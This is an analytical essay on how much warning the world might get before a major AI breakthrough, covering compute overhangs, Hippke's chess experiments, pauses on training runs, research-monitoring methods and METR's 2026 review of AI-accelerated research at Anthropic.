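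His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the designs for everything else in the body, and people with that design invented farming, science and computers. Critics reply that this doesn't show the algorithm is unknown. Some think machine learning has already found much of what the cortex does. They point out that several rivals to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which might mean most of the gains come from scale.

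A related objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found a much better algorithm by now. Byrnes answered that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. The proof has since arrived, and it supports his argument in one way by showing that a valuable result can take more than 150 years to find. But he also expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to good programming software. If one of them can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one might also find the new algorithm, which would make the discovery more likely to happen inside a large company than in a small group.

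Byrnes next assumes that the algorithm will need very little computing power, perhaps a thousandth of what GPT-4 used. That would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten H100s could do in roughly two months. Ten chips fit in a cupboard, so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would reveal the project, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to try.

His critics accept that an efficient version may be possible but expect an inefficient one to come first. If the first version needed a thousand times as much compute as the final one, and efficiency tripled every year, as Epoch AI has measured for language models, the improvement would take

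log(1,000) / log(3) ≈ 6.3 years

A new field might improve much faster than that, especially with AI doing some of the research. But in the meantime, somebody with a very large data centre could be running the inefficient version, and other people would probably notice.

Much of the disagreement is about whether partial versions of a new algorithm would be useful. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work. One critic replies that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took years to develop. People would also combine an early version of the new algorithm with language models to get results sooner. This seems feasible, since *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even a new paradigm would very likely use neural networks, as the brain does. Another critic adds that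 evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the final piece was in place. Byrnes similarly expects partial versions of the new algorithm to get little attention, because they won't do anything that language models can't already do. He compares the algorithm to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch and needed little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman play. His critic answers that game programs took years to pass through the human range, and estimates that going from the level of a skilled Go player to far above the champion's takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

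AI's own history mostly supports the critics on this point. Attention improved translation nearly three years before the transformer, and chain-of-thought prompting was useful more than two years before o1. In both cases specialists noticed the partial version of the idea, but few foresaw how much it would lead to.

Finally, Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from a small group that hardly anybody is watching. An article on the news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes well-funded attempts to replace language models, including Yann LeCun's JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next and so can ignore details that don't matter. The search for alternatives is therefore hardly obscure, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the group working in secret. He thinks it may publish toy models and code that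 everybody can read but almost nobody takes seriously, in which case the information would be public and still give no warning.

His scenario of almost no warning needs all four of these assumptions to hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the scenario's chance would be 0.7^4, or 24%. They are not really independent, because a very simple algorithm would probably also need little compute to run and be quick to finish, so the combined chance is higher. Even 24% would be a high chance for an event that left no time to prepare.

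### One imaginary idea with four outcomes

Suppose a team writes down a new training method on 1 March 2027 and shows on 1 September that it works in a small model. A full-scale training run takes three months if the chips are already in place, or two years including construction if the team needs new data centres. The team either publishes its small demonstration at once or says nothing until six months after the full-scale system works.

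| | New data centres needed | Chips ready |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale system works | 1 September 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Outsiders' warning if the team publishes at once | 24 months | 3 months |
| Outsiders' warning if the team keeps quiet | none; they find out on 1 March 2030 | none; they find out on 1 June 2028 |

Having the chips ready removes 21 months of warning, and keeping the insight secret removes the rest. Even if a secretive team needed new data centres, outsiders could watch them being built for two years without learning what they were for.

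Imitators would also start later. If they copied the secret method as quickly as DeepSeek followed o1, they would catch up on 9 October 2028, 130 days after 1 June. If the first company had its chips ready, it would by then have had the capability to itself for just over ten months. A leak in September 2027, like the one about Q*, could give outsiders up to three months' warning, though probably a vague one.

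## Overhang: what happens when an insight arrives late

A company that already has its chips running can turn an insight into a capability within months. If the insight comes late, the company may also have far more computing power than the insight needs. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually compute, that a new insight could exploit at once. The argument that overhangs make sudden jumps likely has four steps:

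1. Computing power keeps growing whether or not researchers have new ideas.
2. Some capability needs an insight that nobody has had yet.
3. By the time somebody has it, the world's chips can do far more than the minimum the insight requires.
4. The capability therefore arrives at a higher level, or in many more copies, than it would have if the insight had come early.

### How the argument developed

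In the 1980s and 1990s, several AI optimists based their forecasts on hardware. As Shulman and Sandberg (2010) summarise the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades after that, and so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually objected that having fast chips doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

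Sandberg's summary of his talk with Shulman, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. With little computing power left for extra copies, they can then progress only about as fast as chips improve. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving past the level needed, and whoever finishes the program could immediately run many copies of it, or a few very fast ones. Pessimists about software should therefore expect human-level AI to come late and change things suddenly. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival.

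They took the software case seriously because computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. They suspected that much of the work has to be done in order, so 10,000 people could not do in one year what 1,000 do in ten. If so, adding teams raises the hazard rate by less than it would if each team had an independent chance.

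Salamon (2011) made the same point about how fast AI could run, and developed it with Luke Muehlhauser in 2012. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call the result a "computing overhang". In their scenario, AIs copy themselves across the available hardware until they outnumber people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, adds a content overhang, in which an AI that reached human level could quickly read everything on the internet. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong discussion of the book, asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read. The objection was good, since developers did train language models on much of the web long before the models could do most human work. The same participant likewise doubted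 the hardware version because, if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, developers will probably be using a lot of it already.

Neural networks have changed another part of the argument, because training one takes far more computation than running it. To produce one token, a model like GPT-3 needs about two operations for each of its 175 billion weights, or 3.5 × 10^11. Its training took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which would be enough to produce

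3.1 × 10^23 / 3.5 × 10^11 ≈ 890 billion tokens

If a set of chips trained GPT-3 in a month, the same chips could spend the next month running nearly 70,000 copies of it, each writing five tokens a second continuously. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. So a developer can run many copies as soon as training ends, even if no insight was late.

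A late insight makes a bigger difference to training because the developer can use the extra compute to make a more capable model. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post about the term's different meanings, calls this a pre-AGI compute overhang. It exists if somebody could find the algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs are as large as developers could make them.

### What a delay adds up to

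Suppose that an insight becomes usable at a certain amount of training compute, and that the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year. If somebody finds the insight d years after the largest runs pass that amount, the compute available, as a multiple of the compute required, is

g^d

With fourfold growth and a three-year delay, this is 4^3, or 64.

Growth has recently been a little faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI has measured 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Growth may soon slow, because training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly still, at 2.5-fold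 a year.

| Growth in the largest runs | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |
| 4-fold | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3.6-fold | 3.6 | 47 | 605 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |

The size of an overhang therefore depends heavily on how long findable ideas go undiscovered. At fivefold annual growth, a hundredfold overhang takes about 2.9 years to build up. If the hazard rate is 13% a year, the rough figure from Potter's dates for inventions after 1900, an idea has a 67% chance of going undiscovered for at least that long. At 50% a year, the chance is 14%. Critics and supporters of overhang arguments could agree completely about chips and still disagree about overhangs because they expect different hazard rates.

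A company with an important insight could also try to rent other people's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Even if OpenAI had taken over all the world's AI compute, its own would have grown only seven- to tenfold. At its previous growth rate of fourfold a year, it would have reached that level in less than two years anyway.

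Companies are also already using most of those chips to answer customers' questions or choose what people see on Instagram, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang in terms of hardware that its owners can divert to powerful AI, which describes the situation better than "unused". A company that diverts chips loses whatever they were earning, so it would need to be fairly confident in a new idea before committing all its chips to it.

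### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a direct measurement of an overhang. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specially built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 Michael Hippke tried to find out how much computing power a better program would have needed to do the same. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine, and had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He matched each speed to the computers of a particular year.

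Stockfish played at about Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a desktop processor from 1994. Hippke put the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

His results also show how much extra compute helps once a good program exists. On chess's Elo scale, a player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. Starting from the slowest setting, 64 times more compute raised Stockfish from 1910 points, the level of a good club player, to 3051, which no human has ever reached. But a 64-fold increase that ended at the fastest setting raised it only from 3225 to 3407. The same overhang can therefore produce a large jump or a small one, depending on how close the new method already is to the point where more compute stops helping.

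Hippke then tried the reverse test, an old program on a modern computer, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. His first choice, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He had more success comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Good home computers had become about eight times faster over those years, enough to close 30–50% of the gap in playing strength. He credits better algorithms with the rest.

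These measurements are approximate. Hippke compared the two Stockfish versions only in games of 30 seconds or less. In the first experiment, he assumed the 1994 computer had a gigabyte of memory, which almost no desktop had then, although he found that memory makes little difference. A chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach the same level on a 1990s processor, so some modern ideas help much less on old hardware than others.

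Chess also had no sudden jump. The best programs improved fairly steadily because the overhang came from many small improvements that programmers had not made yet. Stockfish's developers find such improvements partly by playing new versions against old ones, in far more games than anyone could have run in 1994. Stockfish could have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer, but programmers at the time would have had great difficulty writing it.

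### Ideas that need compute

Many AI insights may arrive at about the same time as the compute they need, either because researchers need large experiments to find them or because they help only in large models. Much of the transformer's gain, for example, appears only in large models. An insight that becomes useful only at the size of 2027's largest training runs can't build up an overhang before 2027, even if somebody thought of it long before.

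Whether research can continue without more compute depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with thought. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula that economists use for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the compute available for experiments, both relative to today. If the two have equal weight, the speed of progress is

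(½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that progress needs both labour and compute. With ρ = −0.2 and compute fixed at today's level, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times faster. Unlimited labour makes it (½)^(−5) = 32 times faster, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. With ρ = −1, unlimited labour would only double the speed. Until somebody measures ρ, the formula is consistent with almost any view of how much research depends on compute. It also describes average progress, whereas a particular idea that looks useless in every small experiment might remain undiscovered however many researchers there were.

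The case for a large overhang is much stronger when an insight works at small scale. If a student could have tested an idea on one computer ten years ago and nobody thought to, the compute available for it has been growing ever since. Steven Byrnes's brain-like algorithm is the extreme example, because ten H100s might train it in about two months. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If the work could be divided perfectly, Colossus 2 would finish it in about 35 seconds. Real training would take longer because many steps have to happen in order, but the owner could train a far larger version instead.

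An idea that works at small scale may not produce a jump, because compute that is already in place helps only if nothing else is missing. Computers of 1970 could probably have run the 1985 demonstrations of backpropagation, so by 1985 there was a considerable overhang. But deep networks also needed large datasets and better software, and they did not become the dominant method in computer vision until more than 25 years later.

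Reasoning models are a more recent test. If rewarding correct final answers could have worked a year before o1, then at fivefold annual growth the overhang was about a factor of five. A small overhang might produce roughly the modest step that came with o1, although companies were also starting to use more compute for each answer.

One participant in *Superintelligence 6* suggested that an overhang could last until human-level AI if the right algorithm were so different from earlier ones that it did not work at all until it was complete. An overhang can make the resulting jump larger, but, as the participant recognized, anyone who expects such a jump still has to explain why partial versions of the algorithm would be useless.

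### Compute that is already in place

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the next paradigm could spread much faster than the transformer did. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, he says, and companies have now done that scaling. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

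Scaling was the main work for only 23 of the 65 months before ChatGPT, so this would save less time than Alexander suggests, though it could still save a lot. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and a company that already had one could start training as soon as it trusted the idea. But the chips would have to suit the new method, and Hooker's hardware lottery gives some reason to doubt that they would.

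Alexander does not expect a jump, though. He thinks companies will switch to a new paradigm only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue at about the same rate. But progress would stay smooth only if the new method were about as good at full scale as the one it replaced. If it used compute much more efficiently, the first full-scale version would be well above the old trend. The longer language models kept improving before the switch, the more compute would be available for that version.

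### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

Some people have used the overhang argument to oppose slowing AI down. They reason that if the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them, and people have time to adapt. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this reasoning and reply that racing ahead would be suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to make a very capable AI safe.

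How much overhang a pause creates depends on what it stops. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI has estimated that each year better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do. If both trends continued during the pause, each would multiply effective compute by 27, making it 729 times larger by the end.

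| During a three-year pause | Research continues | Research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips keeps tripling each year | 729 | 27 |
| Spending on chips stays at its 2025 level | about 150 | about 6 |
| Nobody makes new chips | 27 | 1 |

The middle row grows because, as Epoch AI points out, flat spending still adds to the stock, and each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year. The estimates in the left-hand column are probably too high. Researchers who can't run large experiments should make slower progress, and investors might buy fewer chips if developers couldn't use them to train better models, though companies would still want chips to serve their existing customers.

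Effective compute would also have reached 729 after three years with no pause, so a pause only replaces three yearly ninefold increases with one large increase at the end. Opponents of a pause consider this dangerous because people would lose the chance to learn from the models in between. Supporters can answer that safety researchers would gain three years, and that governments could raise the limit gradually afterwards. This works only if every important developer obeys, and developers gain more by breaking the rules as the stock of chips grows.

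Stopping chip production as well would keep the overhang smaller. Bostrom favours slower hardware progress for related reasons, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a later post in the same reading group. He thinks more hardware would leave people less time to respond, make it harder to limit how much of it an AI could use, and give small projects, which are less likely to be careful, a better chance of success. Shulman and Sandberg also considered slowing the improvement of chips, but Sandberg asked who would want to do it. They preferred to look for ways to develop the missing software sooner, while there was less hardware for it to exploit, but admitted that this would probably be very hard.

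A ban on large training runs would mostly hold back ideas that need large experiments, the ideas least likely to create an overhang. Researchers could keep looking for ideas that work on a few chips, and if they found one, much more compute would be available for it when the ban ended.

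## Monitoring research for early signs

Anyone who enforces a ban on large training runs, or who just hopes not to be surprised, would want to notice a promising idea before a company trains a large model with it. Some signs of an insight are public, and others are visible only inside companies. Several appear only after somebody has had the idea.

### Before the idea or after it

| Sign | When it appears | What a watcher learns | Example |
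|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups working on one problem | before the insight | which problem people may soon solve, but not how or when | the slowness of recurrent networks in 2016 |
| Small results that improve with size | after somebody states the idea, before a large model uses it | that the idea may be worth far more at full scale | transformers compared with LSTMs |
| Hiring | usually after a company chooses a direction | what the company is betting on | Noam Brown joins OpenAI in 2023 |
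| Sudden silence on a topic | after somebody sees that the topic matters | that the work may be continuing in secret | nuclear fission, 1940–42 |
| Growing use of AI in research | before some insights and after others | that insights in general may come sooner | Anthropic in 2026 |

Only the first sign reliably comes before the insight, and it is little help in predicting the date. For example, people made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper over 45 years. Groups can also converge on the wrong method. In 2023 the best published evidence favoured rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, but DeepSeek later found it did not need this.

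Hiring gave a better hint about reasoning models, because Brown was open about his plans when he joined OpenAI, about 14 months before o1. But AI companies hire specialists all the time, and most of those hires don't lead to anything like o1.

When researchers stop publishing on a topic, it can be a sign of secret work. In the best-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched Western journals in early 1942 for responses to his own discovery about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The silence came after the discovery of fission, but Flerov noticed it more than three years before the first bomb test. Silence is harder to interpret in AI, where the leading companies already publish little about their methods. A researcher may also stop writing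 about a topic because her project failed.

People monitoring research could run their own experiments to look for small-scale results that improve with size. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such comparison from Gundlach's work, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. One H100 can do the larger amount in little more than a minute. A run of 10^19 operations would take it about seven hours, so trying 500 published ideas once each at that size would take about 3,500 chip-hours, a little more than Epoch AI gave each agent in its SDPO test.

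Making each idea work is harder. Claude Fable 5 could not match SDPO's results even when given the paper, so someone who relied on AI agents to monitor research would dismiss some good ideas because the agents had implemented them incorrectly.

### Forecasting from publications

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began trying to detect new technologies automatically. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* explains that experts were doing this slowly, one field at a time, and that few people checked their judgements against what later happened. According to GovLoop, BAE Systems, Raytheon, SRI International and Columbia University won contracts to scan 30 years of technical literature in several languages for patterns of change.

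*An indicator of technical emergence* describes one product of this work, a program that identifies terms becoming popular in a field and then the organisations and authors who use them most. A term has to appear in several papers before anyone can measure its growth, so such a program will miss an idea that has appeared in only one.

IARPA's later ForeST programme added human judgement. Its forecasting tournament, SciCast, asked scientists and engineers about hundreds of future events, and the programme aimed to generate some questions from patterns in papers and patents. IARPA also wanted markets in which people could bet on combinations of events, so that a forecaster could say how much one laboratory's result should change the chance of another result.

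Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick (who had managed FUSE) published a more precise test in 2020. They used citations to sort papers into small research communities, then combined several indicators into one score to predict which communities would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Across hundreds of thousands of forecasts, they beat the accuracy targets set for FUSE in six of nine major fields of science and met them in ten of eleven computing disciplines. Computing, which includes AI, is therefore one of the easier fields for this kind of forecast.

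In Science4Cast, a competition that Mario Krenn and colleagues described in 2023, contestants made predictions about AI research itself. Krenn and colleagues built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from about 143,000 papers, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. Contestants saw the network up to a certain year and predicted which unlinked pairs would later become linked. The best methods used hand-chosen features, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared, rather than learning everything from the raw network.

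Each method was scored on the chance that it would rank a pair of concepts that later became linked above a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods scored above 0.9. But 64,000 concepts form about two billion pairs, and most of the new links are of little interest.

The 2026 successors use language models. They include the tests of language models as science forecasters described earlier and Ai2's *PreScience*, which divides the making of a paper into a series of choices. Given the scientific record up to a certain date, a system must predict who will work together, which earlier work they will build on, what they will contribute and how much attention it will get. This comes closer to predicting an insight than counting popular terms does, but the attention a paper receives is a poor measure of what it adds to capability.

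### Growing topics and new ideas

A research community that doubled in size last year has new doctoral students, grants and unfinished projects that will produce more papers next year. Klavans and colleagues could therefore predict growth from work that already existed. But a breakthrough may begin with one paper that nobody has written yet, and rapid growth usually follows it, as it did after AlexNet.

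A topic can also grow for years because it is fashionable or well funded, without producing a breakthrough. A growth forecast made in 2016 might well have identified attention in neural networks, along with many other topics, but it would not have predicted that somebody was about to remove recurrence from the models.

That removal is also a problem for Science4Cast, because the transformer did not depend on linking two concepts for the first time. Researchers had been using attention for translation since 2014. ResNet similarly improved on highway networks by removing the adjustable gates. A program that looks for new combinations would probably miss such insights.

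### Five papers in fifty thousand

The rarity of breakthroughs causes trouble even for a very good screening program. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose researchers publish 50,000 AI papers a year and five of them are pivotal. A program catches 90% of the pivotal papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag

0.9 × 5 + 0.01 × 49,995 ≈ 504 papers

of which 4.5 on average are pivotal. Fewer than one flagged paper in a hundred is a real find.

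Science4Cast suggests that a program that flags pivotal papers early would be hard to build. Suppose a program has an AUC of 0.9, on the measure Science4Cast uses, and that the scores it gives to pivotal and ordinary papers follow bell curves of equal width. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary papers, it will catch only about 30% of the pivotal ones. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require an AUC of about 0.995.

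| Screen | Pivotal papers caught | Other papers flagged | Pivotal share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.5 | 500 | 0.3% |
| First screen, then experts who keep 80% of pivotal papers and 5% of the rest | 3.6 | 25 | 13% |

The first screen would still be useful. A reader choosing papers at random would find one pivotal paper in every 10,000. The screen improves those odds about ninetyfold, and a small team could read the ten papers it flags each week. But no government could sensibly halt training runs for every flagged paper, since that would mean about 500 halts a year.

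The last row assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the program's, but they often won't be. In 1983, for example, a program would have found few citations for backpropagation, and Hinton would have advised against it too.

Testing a screen would also take years, since people usually recognise pivotal papers in hindsight. With five such papers a year, a five-year trial would include only 25. A screen can't flag unpublished work either, so if companies kept two of each year's five ideas secret, even a perfect screen would catch only three.

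### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how far AI is automating AI research and what effect this has. Some are experiments or staff surveys, and others come from records that companies could keep. For example, software could classify what is on researchers' screens to measure how much time they spend writing code versus checking code that AI wrote. A company could also report computing costs as a share of its research spending, or how much of its compute goes to running its own models internally.

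These measurements mostly cover the amount of research and how well people can oversee it. They could show that the search for ideas is speeding up, but not that anyone has found a particular idea. Chan and colleagues warn that a researcher can seem unproductive for a long time before a major breakthrough. They also point out that most current tests of AI's research ability cover software engineering, so the tests provide little evidence of how well AI can come up with ideas or choose between them.

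The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score is the measurement most likely to reveal an insight. If a company's efficiency normally triples each year, it improves about 1.3-fold in a quarter. A sevenfold gain, about what Ho estimated for the transformer, would be obvious if it came in one quarter. But a company that measured this only in small models could miss a gain that grows with model size. An insight might also raise the highest score a model can reach without reducing the compute needed for scores already reached, and this measurement would not detect it.

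Outsiders can estimate a few of the 14, such as the number of researchers, from sites like LinkedIn. That number may be misleading, because people can become more valuable to a company while AI does only part of their work. Companies can easily survey their staff, but the results are hard to trust. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

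### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at unpublished research so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

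METR saw forecasts for a future model as well as scores for existing internal ones, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

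METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

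Mowshowitz points out that someone who plotted only the public models could see steady progress apart from a single step at Claude Mythos. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that interpretation much harder to believe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment but worked out what it implies. Suppose that compute and better algorithms had each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units without faster growth in compute means that algorithms must contribute three. If the speed of algorithmic progress is

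√(research labour × compute for experiments)

then tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) allows for ideas getting harder to find and puts the increase in labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

If insights also came three times as fast, a hazard rate of 13% a year would rise to about 34% (1 − 0.87^3). But AI agents have been much better at tuning than at inventing, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A company could double its pace through quicker engineering and many small improvements while major ideas arrived no more often. An observer would need to know the size of each gain to tell whether major ideas were also coming faster.

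Anthropic kept that kind of information out of the published report. The company could redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup are also missing, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

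### Who should be told

The case for secrecy is strong when the information would help rivals copy an insight, as the news of o1 did. If a lab published a table showing that reinforcement learning had suddenly become three times more efficient, every competitor would know where to look. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites possible misuse and this kind of commercial sensitivity as reasons to give evaluators deep access while withholding details from the public.

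Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was well above the capability trend of the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that details of a research advance were too "research-sensitive" to publish, though the company had told outside reviewers more. Outsiders therefore learned of the advance at about the same time as they learned what the model could do.

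The case for withholding an overall growth figure is much weaker. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. In an unpublished version, however, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

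Publishing the number 1.97 would have given the public a clearer warning without helping any rival build a better model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

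Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive measurements to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. With so few companies, though, totals can still reveal individual figures. If two developers publish their average, each can use its own figure to work out the other's.

The imaginary training method from the discussion of warning time shows how a confidential report could help. The secretive team demonstrates the method on 1 September 2027, has a full-scale system three months later because its chips are ready, and tells nobody until June 2028. A confidential report in September would give officials those three months to prepare. If the team published the method instead, everyone would get the same warning, but rivals who had chips ready and copied it as quickly as DeepSeek followed o1 would finish by 9 January 2028, nine months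 earlier than if the team had kept quiet. The team's lead would shrink from just over ten months to 39 days.

Whether that is good depends on what the system can do and how much people trust the company that has it. A short lead leaves less time for safety work, while a long one gives a single company a powerful system that nobody else can examine. Confidential reporting to officials avoids some of this dilemma, provided they understand the reports and keep them secret. It also needs an evaluator who can object when a company hides too much. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.
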